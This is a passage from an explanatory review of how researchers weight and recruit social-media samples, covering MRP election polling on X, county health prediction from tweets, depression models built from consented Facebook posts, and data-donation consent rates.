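Raking can miss important combinations of characteristics. Hartman and Huang cite a review of American polls from 2016, which found that weighting by race, region and education separately was not enough, because particular combinations of the three were also underrepresented.

Inverse-probability weighting weights each person by the inverse of their chance of entering the sample, so someone with a 1 in 20 chance gets a weight of 20. Researchers usually have to estimate these chances by comparing people in the sample with the whole population, so they need the same variables for both. In large samples, estimating the chances with logistic regression gives weights equivalent to those from raking on the same variables.

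Multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP) instead uses a regression to predict the outcome for every combination of characteristics. Predictions for small groups draw partly on data from similar groups. The researcher then averages the predictions, weighting each by the number of people in the population with that combination. This requires population counts for every combination, usually from a census. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) applied MRP to web pages, using exact page counts for some groups and estimates for the others, where exact counts weren't available.

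*PoSSUM* (Cerina, 2025) applied multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) to about 1,050 X users just before the 2024 American election. Cerina used GPT-4o to infer each user's sex, age, ethnicity, income, 2020 vote and voting intention from their profile and posts. The census does not record past votes, so Cerina used a survey of 60,000 people to add them to the population table.

The method predicted the winner correctly in 50 of 51 states, counting the District of Columbia as one, though assuming that each state would repeat its 2020 result would have been right in 45. The typical error in the margin between the two main parties was 7.3 percentage points, and only 61 percent of the true margins fell inside intervals meant to contain 90 percent of them. Still, several well-known pollsters had larger errors in the states they covered.

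### Undoing the advantage of frequent posters

A random stream of tweets favours frequent posters, but weighting can correct this fairly well, because anyone can count an account's posts.

Angermaier, Lasser and colleagues (2026) needed a random sample of ordinary users for *Friends as Sensors*, a study of misinformation on X. They collected 17.3 million English tweets from a 1 percent stream over two weeks. The tweets came from 6.9 million accounts, of which 4.3 million met their requirements. They then drew 10,000 accounts, making each account's chance of selection inversely proportional to its average number of tweets per day.

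The correction is approximate because the weights treat an account that posts 20 times a day as 20 times as likely to appear in the stream as one that posts once a day. Over two weeks, it is only about 7 times as likely to appear (94 percent against 13), so the final sample probably contains too few very frequent posters. Basing the weights on the exact chance of appearing would fix this.

The sample leaves out people who posted nothing during those two weeks and accounts with fewer than 100 tweets or 40 followers. Angermaier and colleagues also could not retrieve accounts that had since been deleted, suspended or made private. They describe the result as a roughly uniform sample of eligible, active, English-speaking accounts.

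### Predicting county health from tweets

Age and income are harder to weight by, because platforms rarely reveal them. *Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media* (Giorgi, Lynn and colleagues, 2021) tests whether weighting by inferred demographics helps. The researchers used tweets from 2009 to 2015 by 6.06 million accounts in 2,041 US counties, each with at least 100 accounts. They used these tweets to predict each county's death rates from heart disease and suicide, average life satisfaction, and share of adults in poor or fair health.

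Giorgi and colleagues used models to estimate each user's age, gender, income and education from the user's language. They compared these estimates with the census to give each user a weight, then calculated the weighted average frequency of each word among a county's users. They trained a regression on nine tenths of the counties and used it to predict county statistics for the rest. Official or survey figures existed for these counties, so the team could check whether weighting had improved the predictions.

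Standard weighting mostly made the predictions worse. Without weights, they correlated with the true figures at 0.640 on average. Weighting by age lowered the correlation to 0.487, and weighting by income lowered it to 0.599. Weighting by gender made almost no difference (0.641), and weighting by education helped slightly (0.648). Raking on all four characteristics lowered the correlation to 0.541.

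One cause was that the models' guesses bunched too closely around the average of their training data. In the average county, the median user's estimated age was 22, while Pew's surveys suggest a median of about 29 for Twitter users nationally. The income estimates may even have made users look poorer than the population when they were in fact richer. They put the typical user at $36,437, below the census figure of $48,280, but Pew's data suggest about $58,660. Weights based on the estimates would have given extra influence to richer users, who were probably overrepresented already.

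The other cause was sparse groups. Suppose a county has 100 users, and only two of them fall into an income band that contains 20 percent of residents. Each of the two gets a weight of 10, so together their tweets account for a fifth of the county's average.

Giorgi and colleagues tried three remedies. They stretched the estimates so that their national distribution matched Pew's figures for Twitter users. They merged neighbouring bands until each contained a minimum number of users. They also smoothed the weights by adding k imaginary users with the same make-up as the county's population. If n of a county's N users belong to a group that makes up a share P of residents, the group's share of the sample becomes

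(n + kP) / (N + k).

With k = 10, the weight of 10 in the example falls to 5.5. Stretching the estimates reduced the harm, but most results were still less accurate than the unweighted average. Merging and smoothing produced the first clear gains. The table gives the best version for each outcome. Accuracy is the correlation between predicted and true figures.

| Outcome | Weighted by | Correlation without weights | Correlation with weights | Increase in variance explained |
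|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease deaths | Income, education | 0.753 | 0.769 | 4% |
| Suicide deaths | Income | 0.614 | 0.626 | 5% |
| Life satisfaction | Income | 0.445 | 0.542 | 53% |
| Poor or fair health | Income, education | 0.746 | 0.778 | 9% |

The average increase in variance explained is 17.8 percent, but life satisfaction accounts for most of it. Giorgi and colleagues also chose the settings that worked best on these same counties, so the smaller gains may partly reflect that choice.

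Even the large gain does not prove that the weighted tweets were more representative. The weights bring census information about a county's income into its word averages, and income is related to health and life satisfaction. Predictions could improve for that reason alone. A comparison with a model that received each county's income directly would help test this explanation.

An earlier study by Aron Culotta, which Giorgi and colleagues cite, got better results from ordinary weighting by inferred gender and race. The weighting improved predictions for 20 of 27 health variables, but the study covered only the 100 most populous counties, where sparse groups are less of a problem.

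### How wrong guesses affect the weights

Ordinary classification errors can greatly weaken the correction, as the two-age-group example shows. Suppose a program guesses the age group correctly for 80 percent of the younger people and 80 percent of the older people. It labels 320 people as older, but half of them are younger because the sample contains so many younger people. Support for the party is 45 percent among people labelled older and about 32 percent among people labelled younger. Post-stratifying on these labels gives 0.4 × 32 + 0.6 × 45, or about 40 percent, which removes less than a third of the 12-point error.

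Errors in classifying users' demographics can cause further bias if they depend on the outcome being measured. Cerina's final poll underestimated Hispanic voters' shift towards the Republicans by 17.8 points relative to the polling average. Cerina suggests that GPT-4o may have classified right-leaning Hispanic users as white, partly because it associated minorities with not voting Republican. Weighting such a sample to the correct number of Hispanic voters would give left-leaning Hispanic voters too much influence.

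Researchers could correct for known error rates in inferred age and gender, but they usually measure those rates on a selected group of people too. *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025) tested models on 263 profiles. Annotators had labelled age from birthday posts or statements such as "turning 25 today", and gender from pronouns, first names and selfies. Error rates are probably higher for people who provide no such clues.

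### Learning the weights from European census data

In *Demographic Inference and Representative Population Estimates from Multilingual Social Media Data*, Wang, Hale and colleagues (2019) estimated people's chances of being on Twitter by comparing its users with the census. Their program predicts a user's gender and age band from the name, biography and profile picture, in 32 languages, and identifies organisations' accounts. On profiles labelled by crowd workers, its F1 score was 0.915 for gender but only 0.425 for four age bands. They applied it to 3.2 million Twitter users in 30 European countries and assigned each user to a local region.

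If 1 in 20 young men in a country uses Twitter, each young man in the data stands for 20. The population of a region is then

N = Σ M(a, g) / π(a, g), summed over all ages a and genders g,

where M is the number of Twitter users in a group and π is the group's chance of being on Twitter. A regression of census populations on Twitter counts estimates the values of 1/π, which are inverse-probability weights. This version of the method assumes that π is the same in every region of a country.

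To test the weights, Wang and colleagues left out one region at a time and predicted its population. Predictions based only on the total number of Twitter users were off by 88 percent on average. Using age and gender together reduced the error to 54 percent. Another version let π vary between regions and was fitted to census counts for each age and gender. Its error was 33 percent, although some of that improvement may come from working on a logarithmic scale.

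Leaving out a whole country raised the error of this best version to 81 percent, so weights learned in one country work poorly in another.

The regression may partly compensate for wrong guesses about age because it is fitted to counts based on those guesses, but only if the program makes similar errors in different regions. The test also checks only population counts. Weights that perfectly recover the number of older women in a region could still misrepresent their opinions if the older women on Twitter differ from the rest.

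### Averages and individuals

A model can estimate a population average correctly even when it misclassifies individuals. If it labels 100 Democrats as Republicans and 100 Republicans as Democrats, it still gets both parties' shares exactly right. Similarly, Giorgi and colleagues' correlation of 0.778 for poor or fair health means their model can rank counties fairly well, but it doesn't show whether the model could identify which residents are ill.

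Weights can also help researchers evaluate a model that makes predictions about individuals, as they did for the diabetes model. This assumes that the underrepresented people in the test are as hard to classify as others like them.

Weights used in training make errors on underrepresented people count more, so training puts more emphasis on reducing them. This can help when a model is too simple to fit every group well. It may make little difference when the model is flexible and its inputs already capture everything that affected selection, and very uneven weights make the results less stable. Because a model learns relationships between variables, researchers need to check for bias in those relationships as well as in averages. *Assessing Selection Bias in Regression Coefficients Estimated from Non-Probability Samples* (2020) develops measures for this purpose and uses outside benchmark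 data to find the actual bias in two examples.

### When the trait itself affects disclosure

Suppose true support for the party is again 30 percent among younger people and 60 percent among older people, but supporters are half as likely as others of the same age to state their opinion. The sample will show about 18 percent support among younger people and 43 percent among older people. Weights that match the population's ages perfectly then give an estimate of 33 percent, but true support is 48 percent.

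Demographic weights can also leave a model's measured accuracy unchanged. In the earlier worked example, trait holders with a visible cue disclosed three times as often as those without it, which raised the AUC from 0.60 to 0.73. Suppose older people, with or without the trait or the cue, also enter the sample at half the rate of younger people. Weighting by age restores the correct share of older people, but 56 percent of the trait holders in each age group still have the cue, so the AUC remains 0.73.

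Groups that never appear in the sample can't be reweighted, because their weight would be their population share divided by zero. Merging them with a neighbouring group or using MRP gives an estimate, but only by assuming that the missing people resemble people who do appear. Cerina had trouble finding enough of the youngest and oldest users, and suggested adding data from TikTok and Facebook. That could help with age, but not with people who hide a trait on every platform.

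### How strong would the missing selection have to be?

Sensitivity analysis estimates how much unmeasured selection would overturn a result. In the original example, the weighted estimate was 48 percent, so a researcher might conclude that most people do not support the party. Under the odds formula, true support would be 50 percent if supporters were only about 8 percent less likely than non-supporters of the same age to enter the sample. A difference that small is easy to imagine, so the conclusion is fragile.

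Hartman and Huang developed a more general method for weighted surveys. It compares the weights a researcher used with ideal weights that would also account for a missing factor. The bias is

bias = ρ × √(var(Y) × var(w) × R² / (1 − R²)).

Here var(Y) and var(w) are the sample variances of the outcome and the weights, which the researcher can calculate. R² is the share of the variation in the ideal weights that comes from the error in the weights, and ρ is the correlation between that error and the outcome. The researcher tries different values for R² and ρ. If either is zero, there is no bias, so a missing factor biases the estimate only if it affects both selection and the outcome.

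Two state polls from the 2020 American election illustrate the method. After weighting, Joe Biden led by 4.57 points in Michigan and trailed by 0.37 points in North Carolina. To erase the Michigan lead, the error would have to explain 11 percent of the variation in both the ideal weights and the vote, compared with 1 percent to erase the North Carolina deficit.

To judge whether such errors are plausible, Hartman and Huang measured the effect of leaving out characteristics they had used. To change the predicted winner, a missing factor would have to be more than twice as strong as party identification in Michigan, but only about 30 percent as strong in North Carolina. These comparisons are less reassuring when people enter a dataset by declaring a trait, such as a diagnosis, because their willingness to declare it could easily matter more than their age, gender or any other characteristic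 the researcher has measured.

Adarkwah Yiadom and Andridge (2024), in *Formulating the Proxy Pattern-Mixture Model as a Selection Model*, study cases where the outcome itself affects selection. They translate an abstract sensitivity setting into its effect on people's odds of entering the sample. High settings often imply unrealistic selection, so researchers have reason to rule them out.

Whether a bias matters also depends on the claim. *Sensitivity analysis for incomplete data via unmeasured confounding* (2023) examined an Edinburgh survey that asked students whether they had had sexual intercourse. In the scenarios it considered, missing students biased the estimate by at most about 3 percent of its value. That maximum is small for most practical purposes but about three times the standard error, so a confidence interval could easily miss the true value.

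The same reasoning applies to the model with an AUC of 0.73. Suppose that, among people without the trait, the cue does not affect entry into the sample. If trait holders with the cue were 1.3 times as likely to disclose as those without it, the AUC in the population would be about 0.70. They would have to be nearly 12 times as likely for the cue to be useless. The finding that the cue predicts the trait at all is therefore much more robust than the reported accuracy.

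## Recruiting people first and reading their profiles second

Weights that correct for disclosure depend on disclosure rates, which nobody can estimate from only the people who disclosed. Researchers can avoid this problem by recruiting people before reading their profiles. They start with a sampling frame, a list of the people they could recruit, such as a file of postal addresses or the patients of a hospital. They then measure the trait with a questionnaire or a medical record, and ask for access to each person's accounts. The dataset can then include depressed people who have never mentioned depression online.

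This design has three main forms. In linked surveys, respondents give their account names. In clinical studies, patients share both their posts and their medical records. In data donation, people download their own data from a platform and hand over some or all of it. Zhao, Magu and colleagues (2026), in *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data*, point out that with this design the label need not come from the posts given to the model, whereas with self-declared diagnoses it does.

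People can still refuse, but the researcher can count the refusals, and has often already asked the people who refuse about the trait.

### Twitter names in British surveys

Tarek Al Baghal and colleagues studied consent in three surveys of random samples of the British population. They asked respondents who used Twitter for their account names and for permission to combine their tweets with their survey answers. *Acceptability to participants of novel data linkages* (2022), a report published by the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), describes the surveys, and Al Baghal's slides *Linking survey and social media data* (2023) give the counts.

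| Survey | How people answered | Twitter users asked | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Social Attitudes, 2015 | Face to face | 791 | 37% |
| NatCen Panel, 2017 | Phone | 61 | 34% |
| NatCen Panel, 2017 | Web | 497 | 26% |
| Innovation Panel, 2017 | Face to face | 168 | 40% |
| Innovation Panel, 2017 | Web | 260 | 24% |

More people agreed when an interviewer asked. The difference was statistically significant in the Innovation Panel but not in the NatCen Panel, where few Twitter users answered by phone. Some of the difference may arise because different people answered in each way. NatCen's interviewers phoned only people who had not answered online, and a newly recruited part of the Innovation Panel answered only face to face.

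Few personal characteristics predicted consent. Women were less willing than men in the NatCen Panel, and education, employment and finances made no clear difference in any of the three surveys. The team's publications give conflicting results on age. The ESRC report and the slides describe younger people as more willing in two of the surveys. *Linking Twitter and survey data* and a working paper by Al Baghal (2020), also called *Linking Survey and Social Media Data*, describe them as less willing. Younger people were probably more willing, since a 2022 survey of 3,928 Twitter users from a commercial panel also found that older people agreed less often.

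Conservative supporters and people who supported no party were also less likely than others to agree in that survey. In the NatCen Panel of the same year, people with fewer qualifications and people who went online less often were less willing. Less active Twitter users also tended to refuse, so linked surveys share some of scraped data's bias towards frequent posters.

Consent also depends on how researchers ask. In the 2022 commercial panel, 61 percent of people offered £2 for a valid username agreed, compared with 42 percent of those offered nothing. Consent rates in the American studies that Al Baghal reviews ranged from 27 to 90 percent. The highest came from Pew Research Center, which asked known Twitter users in an online panel a shorter question that said less about what would happen to the data.

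Researchers lose more people after consent. In the Innovation Panel, 163 people gave a username. Of these, 127 had a public account with at least one tweet, 16 had a private account, 14 had given an invalid name and 6 had never tweeted. The 127 usable accounts represent 30 percent of the Twitter users in the survey. The equivalent figure for the NatCen Panel was 20 percent. (The Innovation Panel's consent figures in the table add up to only 131 people, but elsewhere the team counts 171, which would raise the overall consent rate from 31 to 40 percent.)

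The NatCen figures show how many people from the original sample remained at each stage. For every 10,000 eligible people in that sample, about 1,470 answered the 2017 survey. Of those, about 376 used Twitter, 102 agreed to have their Twitter data linked to their survey answers, and 76 had tweets that researchers could read. Collectors who search for public profiles can't calculate these losses, because they don't know how many people their search missed.

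### Emergency patients who shared their posts

In *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records*, Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues (2018) used hospital records to label people. Over 26 months, they approached patients in one urban US emergency department, leaving out children and people who were severely ill or incoherent.

| Stage | Patients |
|---|---|
| Approached | 11,224 |
| Agreed to share social-media data and medical records | 2,903 |
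| Had a medical record the researchers could identify | 2,679 |
| Logged in to Facebook and shared data | 1,175 |
| Had Facebook posts and a recorded diagnosis of depression | 176 |
| Had written at least 500 words before the first diagnosis | 114 |

Only 26 percent of the patients approached agreed, but many of the others may not have used social media. The review *Health data sharing attitudes towards primary and secondary use of data* describes recruitment at the hospital in 2014, when 1,008 of 1,432 Facebook or Twitter users (71 percent) consented. More than half of the people with an identified record then dropped out at the next stage, which required a Facebook login.

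The model used only posts from before the first recorded diagnosis, so it could not simply detect people discussing a diagnosis they had already received. Of the 176 depressed patients, 49 had posted nothing before that date and 13 had written too little.

For each of the remaining 114, Eichstaedt and colleagues randomly chose five patients without a recorded history of depression who had written at least 500 words by the same date. They used only what these controls had written up to then, so changes in Facebook or in the news could not explain differences between the two groups. One patient had too little text, which left 683 patients in total.

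The AUC was 0.69. With 114 depressed patients, the usual margin of error is about 0.06 either way. If the scores in each group followed a normal distribution, a cut-off that wrongly flagged 20 percent of the controls would correctly flag about 44 percent of the depressed patients. In this sample, where one patient in six was depressed, about 31 percent of those flagged would be depressed.

Posts from only the six months before diagnosis gave an AUC of 0.72, but this test included just 56 depressed patients, so the improvement could be due to chance. Posts from three to nine months before diagnosis gave 0.62. Eichstaedt and colleagues concluded that their model was about as accurate as screening questionnaires, but the questionnaire results came from a separate study, one of elderly people, so the comparison is only rough.

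Recruitment did not remove every difference between the groups. Women made up 87 percent of the depressed patients and 75 percent of the controls, but demographics alone gave an AUC of only 0.57, and adding them to the language model did not improve it.

Medical records are also imperfect labels. Doctors miss many cases of depression, and a diagnosis code may record what a patient said about the past. To reduce such errors, Eichstaedt and colleagues excluded 76 potential controls who had related diagnoses or had taken antidepressants. This made the labels cleaner but probably removed some of the people who were hardest to classify.

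*Evaluating the predictability of medical conditions from social media posts* took the same approach to 21 groups of conditions, using posts by 999 consenting patients. Facebook language improved on predictions from demographics for 18 of the 21.

### Depression in Black and White participants

Recruited participants can also report characteristics that a profile may not show. For *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (2024), Rai, Stade and colleagues recruited Americans through the survey company Qualtrics. Participants stated their race, answered the PHQ-9, a standard nine-question measure of depression, and shared their Facebook status updates. The researchers then selected 868 participants, half Black and half White, with similar ages and genders.

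They trained one model on each group, using similar amounts of text, and tested both models on both groups. The table shows the correlation between predicted and reported depression scores.

| | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained on White participants** | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| **Trained on Black participants** | 0.20 | 0.13 |

When tested on Black participants, the model trained on White participants did as well as the one trained on Black participants. The entire drop from 0.39 to 0.13 therefore comes from Black participants being harder for these models to classify. Replacing White training data with the same amount from Black users would not have helped. A second set of models, which used a neural network to represent the text, showed much the same pattern.

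White participants with more severe depression used "I", "me" and "my" more often, but Black participants did not. Earlier researchers had treated frequent use of these words as one of the most reliable signs of depression in writing. Rai and colleagues also found 23 topics expressing negative emotion that were related to depression in the whole sample. For five of them, including self-criticism and worthlessness, the relationship held only among White participants.

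Rai and colleagues matched people on age and gender, but the groups could still differ in income or in what they are willing to write on Facebook. Their claim that the matched design rules out other explanations is therefore too strong. Consent could also have affected the two groups differently. If Black participants who wrote openly about distress were less willing to share their posts, the models would have had less to learn from.

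These results are hard to reconcile with those from the hospital, where 70 percent of the patients were Black. A correlation of 0.13 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.57, well below the hospital model's 0.69. Two features of the hospital model may partly explain the difference: it predicted a doctor's record instead of a questionnaire score, and one of its strongest predictors was talk of hospitals, pain and surgery. Eichstaedt and colleagues gave a single AUC for all patients, so the model could also have been less accurate for Black patients than for White ones.

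Wang and Singh (2023), in *Mitigating demographic bias of machine learning models on social media*, used Twitter accounts linked to a survey to check classifiers for demographic bias. They consider surveys too expensive for studies of millions of users. A small recruited sample can still test a model trained on a larger, cheaper dataset.

### Donating a copy of one's own data

European data-protection law gives people the right to a copy of the data a platform holds about them. This copy can include private messages, searches and viewing histories, which scrapers cannot collect, so it contains some information even about people who read and watch but never post.

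Donating takes more effort than giving a username, because a person has to request the file, wait for it, download it and upload it to the researchers. Keusch and colleagues (2024), in *Do you have two minutes to talk about your data?*, studied more than 900 German Facebook users. About 80 percent were willing to donate, but according to Zhao and colleagues, only about a third of those succeeded, or roughly 27 percent of the total. People who trusted researchers were more likely to be willing and to finish.

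Wedel and Ohme (2026) found much lower rates in *Longitudinal Data Donation Behavior and Data Omission across Four Social Media Platforms*. They asked 2,318 members of a German online panel to donate data after a survey in 2024, and invited the panel again in 2025. They paid €5 for the first donation and €3 for each additional one.

| Platform | Users who donated in 2024 | Users who donated in 2025 | 2024 donors who did not donate again |
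|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 8.2% | 9.9% | 74% |
| YouTube | 7.8% | 10.6% | 71% |
| TikTok | 5.8% | 7.2% | 84% |

The higher rates in 2025 do not necessarily mean that people had become more willing, because those who came back for another survey may have been more cooperative from the start. Facebook is missing from the table because it changed its file format during the second round, and the researchers' program failed to read an unknown number of the files.

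*Donate or Create?* (2025) compared asking people for their existing posts with asking them to write new ones. Far more people declined when asked for existing posts, and many of them mentioned privacy. Those who wrote new posts were older and less likely to be students than those who gave existing ones, so samples of donors may be too young.

*How Much Data Should I Request?* (2026) found that asking for a longer Facebook or Instagram history increased dropout, largely because the platform took longer to deliver the file. Asking for a shorter history keeps more people in the study but provides less data for a text model.

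Donors can also choose what they hand over. Wedel and Ohme let people delete individual entries before submitting their files. Those who did were mostly first-time donors, but their deletions made the data significantly less complete. Some donation software removes all message text, keeping only details such as the time and length of each message. This protects the donor and the people they wrote to, but the remaining data cannot be used to train or test a text classifier.

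### What researchers can learn about people who refuse

Critics often object that donation studies lack data on people who do not take part, as Bruns (2026) notes in *How Representative Are Data Donations?*, a summary of a conference talk by Ernesto de León. Researchers can partly answer this objection by asking about the trait before they request the data.

Suppose 1,000 platform users fill in a depression questionnaire, and 200 are depressed. If 25 percent of the depressed people and 40 percent of the others share their posts, the dataset has 50 depressed people and 320 others. The researcher can see that depressed people were less willing to share, and can restore the original numbers by giving each depressed person a weight of 4 and each of the others a weight of 2.5.

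The weights correct the base rate, but the AUC may still be wrong if depressed people who write about their feelings are more willing to share their posts than those who don't. Researchers cannot check for this directly because they have not read the posts of people who refused to share them.

Paying a random part of the sample offers an indirect check. Suppose a classifier is right about 80 percent of the people who agree without payment and 77 percent of those who agree when offered £2. If the offer raises consent from 42 to 61 percent and puts nobody off, accuracy among the extra people is only about 70 percent:

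(0.61 × 77 − 0.42 × 80) / (0.61 − 0.42) ≈ 70.

This would suggest that reluctant people are harder to classify, and that those who refuse even when offered payment may be even harder. The random offer could also be the extra variable that makes Heckman's correction more reliable.

Small samples limit such checks. If a fifth of the 127 people with usable accounts in the Innovation Panel had a trait, an AUC of 0.70 would have a margin of error of about ±0.12. Half of these people had written 306 tweets or fewer, so a text model would also have little text from some of them.

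Even when researchers recruit people first, they have no posts to analyze from those who never post. They can use a survey to find out how many such people there are and how many have the trait, which is enough to work out what share of the population a text model could cover at most. To make predictions about people who never post, researchers would need a model that uses other data, such as donated viewing histories, and would have to test it separately.

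### Access under Article 40

A platform has a nearly ideal sampling frame for its own users because it has a record of every account, including private accounts and those that never post. Under Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, approved researchers can obtain data, including non-public data, from very large platforms and search engines. This access is meant for studying risks to society in the EU, so a project on trait prediction would have to fit that purpose.

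With a random sample of accounts, researchers could measure how many are public, how many have enough text for a model and how many state a given trait. If the platform also helped send survey invitations to a random sample, researchers could compare the activity of people who answered with that of everyone invited. They would still have to ask about diagnoses and votes, because the platform would not have this information for most users. The sampling frame would also list accounts rather than people and leave out anyone who does not use the platform.

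The studies described here relied on participants' consent rather than Article 40. *What do people do online?*, a set of workshop slides on data donation, says that platforms are not providing data as European law requires, and that the EU has started to sanction platforms such as X and TikTok.
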